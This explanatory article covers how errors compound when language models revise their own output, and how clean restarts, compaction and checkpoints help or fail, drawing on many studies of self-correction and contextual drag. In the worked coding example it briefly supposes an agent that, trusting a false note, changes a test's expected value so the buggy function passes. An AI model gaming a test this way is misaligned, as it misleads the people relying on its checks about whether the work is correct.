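# How errors compound when language models revise their own work, and when a clean restart helps

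## What a model carries from one revision to the next

Iterative revision means giving a language model its own earlier output and asking for a better version. Researchers also call it self-refinement or self-correction. People do this when they ask a chatbot to fix a paragraph it wrote. A coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands, does it automatically when it runs a test, passes the failure message to the model and asks for a repair. A second attempt can fix a mistake, repeat it or break something that was right, depending partly on what the model reads before it writes.

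Language models keep no memory between calls. A model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same, and each call starts from the context, which is the text that the software supplies. A chat program keeps track of a conversation by sending it again with each new message, or as much of it as fits. An error from the first attempt can therefore reach the second only through text in the context or a file that the model opens.

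*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of the revision loop, in which one model does every step. The model first writes a draft from the task. It then receives the task and the draft, with a prompt that asks for specific criticism, and writes feedback. Next, it receives the draft and the feedback and writes a new draft. A revision round is any pass in which a model receives a draft, possibly with feedback, and returns a new version. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the paper's experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop.

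The third step could work with the latest draft alone. Madaan and colleagues chose to keep everything:

new draft = M(instruction, task, draft 0, feedback 0, draft 1, feedback 1, …, latest draft, latest feedback)

Earlier drafts were kept in the model's context because a model that can see its past mistakes may avoid repeating them. Later experiments found the opposite effect in some settings. Errors in the context raised the rate of new errors (self-conditioning), and a wrong draft pulled new answers towards similar errors (contextual drag).

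Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, sort the same material into four inputs: the task, the current draft, the feedback on that draft, and whatever history the software retains. This division is useful because software can delete the history without changing the other three.

### One bug through two rounds

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the mean of the last *n* numbers in a list, or of all the numbers if the list has fewer than *n*. The model writes this and saves it in a file called `stats.py`:

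```python
def last_n_mean(values, n):
    recent = values[-n:]
    return sum(recent) / n
```

The bug is in the last line, which divides by *n* even when the list is shorter than that. For the list [4, 8] and *n* = 3, the function returns 4 when it should return 6.

In round one, the context holds the task, the draft and a report that a test expected 6 but got 4. Suppose the model attributes the failure to the wrong line. It writes that the slice `values[-n:]` fails on short lists, and replaces it with `values[max(0, len(values) - n):]`. In Python, both expressions select the same numbers whenever *n* is at least 1, so the test still gets 4.

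In round two, the context holds the task, the first draft, the first test report, the model's explanation about the slice, the second draft and the second test report. The new report is as accurate as the old one, but the model now reads it alongside a confident wrong explanation and two drafts that both end in `/ n` without comment. The model may notice the divisor this time, or it may go back to the slice.

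### Where the error can persist

The transcript, which is the record of earlier messages, reasoning, drafts and tool results in the context, now contains the false claim about the slice. The work state, which is the thing being built (here `stats.py`), contains the wrong divisor. If the model has also written a summary or plan, that file might contain the false line "short lists: fixed", which a later session has no obvious reason to check.

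Suppose someone now deletes the transcript and opens a new session in the same folder. This removes the claim about the slice but doesn't change the files, so `stats.py` still divides by *n* and the test still gives 4. The new session may have a better chance of finding the fault.

A model can also copy its errors from one place to another. If it left a comment above the slice saying that the slice handles short lists, the wrong diagnosis is now in the code and will remain there after the transcript is gone. The false line in the plan could do more damage, because a model that relies on it in a new session might treat the test as wrong and change the expected value to 4.

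Jiang and colleagues tested a similar case, using short texts instead of code. They asked models to revise a text until it met exact rules, such as a word count. A checking program reported every remaining violation after each attempt, for up to eight revisions. Failed runs tended to get stuck. In 84.8% of the failed word-count runs, the model at some point returned a draft byte-for-byte identical to an earlier one. The researchers continued the loop twice from each of 203 of these stuck points, once with the full history and once without it. Both continuations had the same task, current draft, checker's report and number of rounds left.

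Removing the history raised the share of runs in which the next draft broke out of the repetition by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 for GLM-4 9B, two small open models. Final success rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM, because the model still had a wrong draft to fix. With other small models and other kinds of rule, removing the history changed the rate of escape by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. Every run in the test had already stalled, so the low success rates are weak evidence about ordinary revision.

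### What each kind of restart keeps

A clean-state restart is a new session without the old transcript. The material it starts from is called the baseline. In a cold restart, the baseline is the original task alone, while a warm restart also keeps selected files, notes or code edits from the earlier work. A checkpoint is a saved work state that has passed a specified check. Compaction is a milder step in which the session continues but a summary replaces the older parts of the transcript.

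| Option | Keeps | Discards | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Transcript, files and notes | Nothing | The wrong explanation and the wrong divisor both remain |
| Tell the model to disregard earlier material | The same, plus a new instruction | Nothing | Both remain, and the model still reads the explanation |
| Compact | Files, recent messages, a summary of older ones | The full text of older messages | The divisor remains; the explanation may survive in the summary |
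| Warm restart | The task and selected files, notes or edits | The transcript and everything unselected | The explanation goes unless a note or code comment repeats it; the divisor remains if `stats.py` comes along |
| Return to a checkpoint | The task and the last version that passed its check | Later edits, and the transcript too if a new session starts | The divisor goes only if the check was able to catch it |
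| Cold restart | The original task | Everything else | Both go, but the model may write the same bug again |

The result in the checkpoint row depends heavily on the test that decides what is saved. Suppose the only test had asked for the mean of the last two numbers in [2, 4, 6]. The first draft correctly returns 5, so the faulty function would have been saved as a checkpoint, and every return to it would have restored the bug. A cold restart would discard the faulty function, but if `stats.py` also contained ten working functions, it would discard those too.

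Real systems mix these options. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths solver in which a small separate network decides after each attempt whether to accept the answer, re-examine the reasoning or try a different method. The next prompt contains the original problem and short summaries of earlier attempts, typically 90 to 95% shorter than the reasoning they replace. Even when the prompt tells the model to try a completely different method, it includes those summaries, so this is compaction plus an instruction, and the model can still read its old answers.

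A model can regenerate a solution "from scratch" and still receive information about an earlier attempt. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) includes a version of Self-Refine that regenerates the whole solution in each round, but the prompt includes a notice that an earlier attempt failed, along with the feedback on it. The paper's own method, Thought-ICS, keeps a validated opening part of the solution and rewrites the rest, which is close to returning to a checkpoint within a single chain of reasoning.

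### Self-feedback and outside feedback

Deleting text gives a model no information about what is wrong with its work. In the example, a test supplied at least part of that information. External feedback like this can come from a test, a person, a search engine or another model. Self-feedback is the model's own judgment of its draft, and the early dispute over self-correction was largely about whether that judgment is useful.

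Madaan and colleagues reported gains from self-feedback on most of their seven tasks. With self-feedback, GPT-4 sped up 36.0% of programs, up from 27.3%, and the preference score for its dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Mathematics was the exception, where its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty was in detecting errors, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source could identify an answer as wrong, the gain in maths grew to more than five points.

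In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues looked at why other groups had found larger gains in reasoning. Some of those experiments had used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 grade-school maths problems started at 95.5%. It rose to 97.5% under that rule, but without the key it fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two.

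Huang and colleagues also found a fault in one of the Self-Refine tasks, which asks for text containing a long list of given concepts. The feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the first-draft prompt did, so self-correction could look effective because the first draft had been poorly prompted. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

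Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and mostly agreed with Huang and colleagues. The survey found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks through prompted self-feedback alone. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for it, and on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those with answers that a model can verify part by part. The survey identified producing the feedback as the bottleneck.

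Models improved a great deal after that, but the bottleneck remained in 2025. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. When models revised without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best final score, but its pass rate rose only from 29.5% to 31.3% over five turns. When it was told which items it had failed, it reached 94.7%, though that figure is generous because the feedback came from the same checklist used to grade the answers. In a more informative third run, the model received the complete checklist but no advice on how to fix anything, and it reached 75.8%. It could make many of the repairs once it had a list of what to look for.

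Some models often fail to fix their errors even with good outside feedback. Jiang and colleagues tested models on short texts with checkable rules, using a checker that correctly reported every violation. Average final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026.

Self-feedback carries a further risk, which grows with the quality of the first draft. A regression is a revision that turns a correct work state into an incorrect one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes *p* for the share of answers that are right at the start, *c* for the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *γ* for the share of right answers that it breaks. Revision helps on balance only if

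*c* > *γ* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The multiplier *p* / (1 − *p*), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that breaks 6% of its right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. Reitich applies the same calculation to GPT-4's first round of revision in the study by Huang and colleagues, where the score fell from 191 correct answers to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so revision must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones.

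Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the answers that revision fixed and the answers it broke for 29 open models that revised once without outside help. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a yes-or-no reading test, in 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and in 9 of 26 on causal inference. The largest maths gain that Zhang highlights, 25.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, started from an accuracy of 17.4%, which is very low for this model and suggests another poor first draft. Llama 3.1 70B, a more typical case, began the reading test with 89% of its answers right, then fixed 122 wrong answers and broke 159 right ones. It fixed 35% of its errors, but needed to fix 46% to keep its accuracy from falling.

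## A running sum with planted mistakes

The repair and breakage rates above describe a single round of revision. Over a long task even a small error rate adds up, and the usual estimate of how quickly comes from one line of arithmetic. Assume that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that *p* never changes, that one step's result has no effect on the next, and that nobody corrects a mistake. The chance of completing *t* steps without an error is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times:

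success over *t* steps = *p*ᵗ

Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives *H*, the number of steps that the model can complete at that rate:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *p* = 0.99, a model gets through about 69 steps half the time. With *p* = 0.999, it gets through about 693, so raising step accuracy by less than one percentage point lets the model complete tasks ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress that looks slow on short tests can still be fast on long tasks. If the model must succeed 90% of the time, it can manage only about 10 steps at *p* = 0.99.

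In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the one before. The formula predicts success in about 14% of runs at *p* = 0.99. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were right, which implies an accuracy of roughly 99.75% per step if accuracy was constant. That figure overstates the model's reliability because it excludes another 71 sessions that never produced an answer. Some looped or stopped early, and others were development runs that the researchers aborted.

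### Where the formula breaks down

If a run can recover from mistakes, the share of correct runs doesn't have to sink towards zero. Suppose that at each step, a correct run has a 1% chance of going wrong and a run that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track. The share of correct runs then levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

Real agents often miss the chance to recover. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out every run that an agent rescued.

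Step accuracy may also change during a run, and researchers disagree about the direction. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord later concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that this kind of data can't settle the question. If a test mixes easy and hard tasks, agents fail the hard ones early, and the surviving runs are mostly on easy ones. The average failure rate then drops even if the rate within each task is constant.

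Other studies found that agents do worse than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. The formula then predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Both results could mean that errors lead to more errors, or that the later steps of a real task are harder.

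A wrong value can also make later steps wrong without any new mistake. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examines one run of a 64-step sum in which 19 steps failed because the model missed a value it needed. Another 26 failed only because they built on a result that was already wrong. A fair test of whether errors make new errors more likely therefore needs steps of equal difficulty and a score that doesn't count inherited errors as new ones.

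### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues built a task with both properties. The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the right replies are 88 and 57. The user supplies the plan (the order of the words) and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

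The researchers ran seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 sequences each and scored them in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so each mistake counts only once.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the task accuracy of the best one, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 95.5% would do about as well, but turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on.

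In separate tests, the models were close to perfect at looking up words and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. The full task was harder, which suggests that the difficulty lies in updating the total while also looking up words.

### Separating errors from length

By turn 100 the context is longer than it was at turn 1 and contains more of the model's mistakes. Either could lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be false. For instance, a false reply to "coach" might be 41 when the right total is 57. They then asked the model for the next total and measured its accuracy at a fixed turn.

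In an error-free history, every earlier reply is right, so a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the conversation. Histories with different shares of false replies have the same number of turns and nearly the same length. If accuracy at turn 100 differs between them, the errors are responsible:

- loss from length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 with no planted errors
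- loss from errors = accuracy at turn 100 with no planted errors − accuracy at turn 100 with planted errors

The smaller models lost accuracy in two ways. With an error-free history, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The second loss is self-conditioning, although the researchers wrote these errors themselves and placed them where the model's own replies would be.

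Larger models avoided the accuracy loss from longer sequences, but not the loss from planted errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but their accuracy still fell as the planted error rate rose. The researchers ran only 20 to 50 sequences on each of the largest models to save money, so small differences between those models mean little.

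Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. Training rewards a model for predicting how a text is likely to continue. After a series of correct sums, the likely continuation is another correct sum, but after a series of wrong ones it may be another wrong sum. This would explain why size doesn't help, since larger models are better at continuing a pattern. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

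However, self-conditioning can't explain the early collapse in task accuracy, because a run fails at its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes. Self-conditioning affects the steps after that, when the model has to keep working with its error in view, which is also the usual situation in revision.

### Models that reason before answering

The models above had to give the total immediately. Qwen3 also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. With thinking on, its accuracy at turn 100 was about the same at every planted error rate, even when all earlier replies were wrong.

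The paper offers two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, may have weakened the model's tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts its reasoning from scratch each time. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

Old totals are unusually easy to ignore in this task because all the words are still in the user's messages, so a model can in principle add everything up again from the beginning. A model editing a program, however, has to read the program, including the faulty parts. In later experiments, wrong drafts still misled reasoning models on harder problems.

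Asking an ordinary model to "think step by step" didn't have the same effect. Gemma 3 models stopped writing out their steps once the earlier turns showed only answers, so the researchers had to keep the earlier steps in the history. Changing only the final number would then have left correct steps above a wrong answer, so the researchers used a program to generate faulty steps. Accuracy still fell as the error rate rose. The faulty steps could contain a wrong lookup or a wrong addition, and the experiment doesn't show which did more harm.

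### Checking the total or removing the history

Sinha and colleagues also tried to remedy self-conditioning by telling the model in each turn to check its last total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the next number. Gemma 3 models with step-by-step reasoning improved in the early turns, but the checks added so much text that the models filled their context windows sooner and then failed more abruptly. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, because they often failed at the check itself, sometimes through arithmetic mistakes.

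Taking several answers and choosing the most common one brought only a marginal gain on Gemma 3 12B when the researchers matched the total amount of text to what step-by-step reasoning would have used.

Removing history worked better. In a test on Gemma 3 12B, the software kept only the most recent turns, and the fewer it kept, the longer the model went on giving correct updates. Keeping fewer turns both shortens the context and removes visible mistakes, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing mistakes.

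The remedy depends on a special feature of the task: the next answer requires only the last total and the new word. That total is the work state, and it exists only in the transcript. Deleting the whole transcript would delete the total, while keeping the last turn keeps any error in that total.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that such an inherited error can persist. Qwen3 8B, with thinking off, processed a list of records and began every reply with a count of the records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one earlier reply so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding 1 correctly to the false number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put a line stating the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number, usually at the next step.

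A summary can supply that number if something reliable writes it. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three older models 100-turn tasks such as tracking a budget or a stock of parts. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions didn't get harder. Accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher when a separate program computed the exact current state and the model was given only that state and the new message. This summary shortened the context, removed the old replies and corrected the state all at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change helped. Few real tasks come with a program that can compute the correct state.

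In a separate experiment on 48 short maths problems, Şenol kept the user's messages and removed the model's replies. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 68.8% to 89.6% and Mistral 7B's from 6.3% to 35.4%. Llama 4 Scout's rose from 85.4% to 95.8%, but with so few problems that difference could be due to chance.

Removing the wrong part of the history can make a run fail. In Pai and Xian's hash experiment, gpt-oss-120b succeeded only when the software gave it its earlier reasoning at every turn. Moving the same words into the model's ordinary replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 of the 196 calls. Unlike the running sum, the hash requires the model to carry four long numbers from call to call and rotate their order each time, which may be why it needed its earlier reasoning.

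### From the running sum to real tasks

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in three tests of agents: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and GAIA (questions that require research and tools). They read every annotation that other researchers had made on a public collection of failed runs, searching for failures in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of its own previous output. They estimated that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning.

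These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running sum. An agent may repeat a search because it has seen itself do so, or because it has no better idea, and the log would look the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling a finished run can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring the agent to the same point, changing only its history and letting it continue. Sinha and colleagues changed the history in the running sum, but not in the three agent tests.

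The running sum also has only one correct plan, whereas a programmer's assistant can choose among many good ones, and some of its mistakes are easy to undo. A model gets no credit in task accuracy for noticing and correcting a mistake. Replies in the wrong format also count as errors. About a tenth of all replies had this problem, with a higher share among those from Qwen3 8B, which sometimes wrote out the addition where only the total should go.

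A more serious limitation is that the task has no files or other surroundings for a mistake to change, so correcting a false total in the conversation corrects everything. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the conversation is corrected but the mistake remains outside it. Their agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by calling tools. The researchers stopped the runs at 319 points after an agent had entered a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, two models of 2026, continue from there.

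In one version, they rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The share of the next unfinished entries that ended up right fell from 50% to 44%. In another version, they left the mistake in the history and added a note identifying it and giving the right value. This raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. An error-free history helped in the running sum because it was true, but here it hid a correction that the agent still had to make.

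### Evidence from the models of 2026

The closest tests on newer models use other tasks, and their results are mixed. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares three versions of the same long conversations, in which the model sees its own earlier replies, a fixed set of replies from GPT-5.5, or only the user's messages. On one group of tasks, 17 models averaged 61.3% with their own replies, 75.4% with GPT-5.5's and 75.1% with none. The paper concludes that a model's own history made it lose track of the current state. On another group of tasks, which depend on remembering minor details, removing the replies lowered the average from 44.3% to 41.2%.

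Results varied considerably between models. On the tasks where history did harm, GPT-5.5 rose from 85.5% to 90.1% when it saw no earlier replies, so even a strong model did worse with its own history. DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking on did not improve when its earlier replies were removed (73.5% and 73.4%), but it reached 80.5% when it saw GPT-5.5's replies. It seems to have benefited from good earlier answers more than it suffered from its own. Unlike the running sum, these comparisons do not control the number of errors.

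How much errors compound also depends on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on radio conversations of 36 turns, with either their own earlier replies or the real controller's in the context. With light prompts, the results were indistinguishable. With an over-detailed prompt, models that saw their own replies drifted away from the real controller's within ten turns and never recovered, while models that saw the real replies stayed steady. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff, but handled it correctly once the real history was restored.

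In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong replies earlier in the conversation and varied how many there were. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, these replies lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 by an average of 37%. Gemini reasoned before answering, using at most 2,048 tokens (word fragments). In three small open models, one wrong reply lowered average accuracy by 10 to 42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24 to 62%.

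This looks like the pattern in the running sum, but here the planted replies were wrong answers to the same question the model had to answer next. A model could go wrong just by copying them, whereas an old total is rarely the right reply to a new word. Copying was common, since after ten planted errors on a set of graduate-level science questions, between 75% and 99% of the wrong answers from seven small models were identical to the planted one.

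## Solving problems after reading a wrong draft

A model can simply copy an earlier wrong answer. In ordinary revision, however, the draft is usually a full worked solution, and a model can reject the draft's final answer but still follow its reasoning. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this pull towards similar errors, called contextual drag, harms models that reason at length before they answer.

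The experiment covered 11 models and eight tasks. Four tasks were sets of problems from the AIME and HMMT maths contests of 2024 and 2025. The others were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge), CRUXEval-I (reasoning about short programs) and the Game of 24 (an arithmetic puzzle). The researchers tested eight open models on all the tasks but, to save money, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro only on the maths. They took 16 answers per question and compared accuracy with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts.

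When there was a draft, the prompt told the model to go through it step by step, stop at the first fatal error, declare the draft correct or incorrect, and then write a complete solution. The model could adopt a correct draft or reuse sound ideas from an incorrect one. In the main test every draft was wrong, but the prompt didn't reveal that.

### Choosing the problems and the drafts

The researchers wanted drafts that a competent model would write, because an absurd draft might lower accuracy for uninteresting reasons. For each task, they first ran the open models without drafts and picked the three most accurate. They kept only the questions on which these three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers, and used the wrong answers as drafts. They removed the reasoning that came before each answer and kept the written solution.

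This left 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, 132 of the 198 GPQA questions and 653 of the 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles. The scores below are therefore for fairly hard problems that good models sometimes solve. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, solved 72.7% of the full AIME 2024 set but 51.9% of the ten selected problems. It was never among the top three, so all its drafts came from other models.

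The sample is only ten problems, so the score moves by ten points if one of them goes from always right to always wrong. The paper's confidence intervals, about ±1.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B on this set, are too narrow to account for the uncertainty from which problems were chosen.

### How much accuracy fell

| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.88% | 17.50% | 21.25% |
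| Qwen3 32B | Game of 24 | 78.48% | 43.40% | 25.47% |
| Nemotron 32B | AIME 2024 | 83.75% | 67.50% | 63.13% |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 87.50% | 81.73% | 82.69% |
| GPT-5 | HMMT 2024 | 76.56% | 77.73% | 76.56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2024 | 98.75% | 98.75% | 95.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | HMMT 2024 | 21.88% | 22.27% | 26.95% |

Reading one wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers on AIME 2024 from 83 to 28 out of 160, and GPT-5's on AIME 2025 from 182 to 170 out of 208. It lowered the average score of the eight open models by between 8 points (HMMT 2024) and 30 points (MMLU-Redux and the Game of 24).

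The cases with no drop are at both ends of the accuracy range. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly every problem with or without a draft. Qwen3 8B had little accuracy to lose on HMMT 2024, and its drafts came from stronger models, so even a wrong one may have contained useful steps. The results for the two Gemini models need some caution because the paper lists identical scores for them in all three conditions on AIME 2025, which may be a copying error.

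The effect persisted with more attempts. With five tries at each AIME 2024 problem, GPT-OSS-20B reached a right answer 83% of the time without a draft and 40% of the time with one.

### Measuring resemblance in the Game of 24

Lower accuracy alone doesn't show that models repeat the errors in the draft, since a long draft might just distract them. The Game of 24 makes it possible to measure how closely a new answer resembles the draft. The player gets four whole numbers between 1 and 13 and must combine them with arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. Any answer forms a tree, with the numbers at the leaves and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation.

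Suppose the task is to make 24 from 2, 4, 6 and 8, using each number once, and the wrong draft is (8 + 4) × 2 − 6, which makes 18. Starting with (8 + 4) × 2 is tempting because it already makes 24, but it leaves the 6 unused. Changing the minus to a plus gives (8 + 4) × 2 + 6, which is only one edit from the draft but makes 30. Reaching the correct answer (8 + 4) + (2 × 6) takes three edits: changing the minus to a plus, deleting the old multiplication, and inserting a new one between the 2 and the 6. Another correct answer, 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2), takes even more edits.

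Cheng and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from each wrong draft, both when the models had read the draft and when they hadn't. On average, answers were closer to the draft when the models had read it. This was also true when the models read two drafts, and when the researchers removed the sentence that allowed models to reuse sound ideas.

The average distance doesn't show how the answers came to resemble the draft. It would fall if many answers moved slightly towards the draft, or if a few models copied the draft's expression exactly and the other answers stayed the same. An answer close to the draft can still be correct, as the three-edit answer above shows.

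A similar pattern appears when models write programs. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models wrote a nearly identical program far more often when they could see their earlier one than when they started again without seeing it. Within each model, accuracy was also lower in the conditions where the attempts were more alike.

### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

If a wrong draft did harm only because the model failed to notice the error, a warning should prevent the harm. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to say repeatedly that the draft's answer was wrong and to forbid copying it. The model still had to go through the draft and find the mistake.

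The warning raised the GPQA score of Nemotron 32B, an open reasoning model from Nvidia, from 49.4% to 64.9%, close to the 66.8% it scored without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5% on AIME 2024. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning on all four maths sets, falling from 43.8% to 25.0% on AIME 2024. The paper doesn't explain why.

On MMLU-Redux, five of six models scored higher with a draft correctly labelled as wrong than with no draft. The questions are multiple-choice, so the label rules out one option.

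The researchers also looked at cases from the main test in which the model itself had declared the draft incorrect. Nemotron 7B scored 83.1% on AIME 2025 in these cases, against 67.8% without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5% on AIME 2024, against 51.9%. This comparison favours the runs with drafts, because a model may call a draft wrong only after it has found the right answer. Nemotron's gain is therefore weak evidence that a wrong draft can help. GPT-OSS-20B's loss is fairly strong evidence that spotting an error isn't always enough. In the Game of 24, where checking a draft takes only simple arithmetic, GPT-OSS-20B recovered completely once it had spotted the error, scoring 79.0% against 78.5% without a draft.

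In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested what two newer models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, do after noticing evidence against a wrong answer they are considering. The models solved rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. From points where a model had noticed such evidence, the researchers let it continue either with or without its earlier reasoning. Without the reasoning, it still had the puzzle and a standard note on the evidence and its conflict with the answer.

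Removing the reasoning cut the share of runs that kept the wrong answer from 56.7% to 25.0% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 47.7% to 9.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Correct answers rose much less, from 6 to 11 out of 60 for Plus and from 5 to 7 out of 44 for Max. When the models dropped a wrong answer, they usually replaced it with another wrong one. Removing the reasoning also caused more errors on puzzles where the model already had the right answer.

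### Checking, revising and filtering the draft

For GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction to check the draft caused much of the loss in accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, the model's score on AIME 2024 with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 41.3%. Across the four maths sets, this change recovered between 57% and 84% of the lost accuracy. The fall from 51.9% to 17.5% therefore reflects both the wrong draft and the particular checking procedure. But the instruction isn't always harmful, since Nemotron 32B did worse on GPQA without it.

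The researchers then tried two ways of cleaning up the draft. In the first, the model revised the draft in one call, then solved the problem in another with the revised draft in the context. In the second, the model wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, kept only the steps of the draft that seemed correct and fitted the plan, and solved the problem with those steps in the context. The researchers didn't tell the model to check the cleaned-up draft in the final call, so the fair comparison is with an original draft that the model also wasn't told to check.

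| What the model saw | GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | Nemotron 32B, HMMT 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | Nemotron 32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 58.6% | 80.4% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
| Wrong draft, told to check it | 20.5% | 65.5% | 16.9% | 49.4% |
| Wrong draft, told that it is wrong | 27.1% | 77.1% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Wrong draft, not told to check it | 42.3% | 67.6% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| Revised draft | 62.2% | 74.4% | 33.3% | 48.2% |
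| Filtered draft | 45.8% | 92.0% | 43.7% | 68.5% |

Filtering recovered most or all of the loss on GPQA, but much of it remained after revising. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the wrong draft still influences the model while it revises, whereas the plan used for filtering comes from a call that did not include the draft. On HMMT 2025, however, GPT-OSS-20B did much better with revision.

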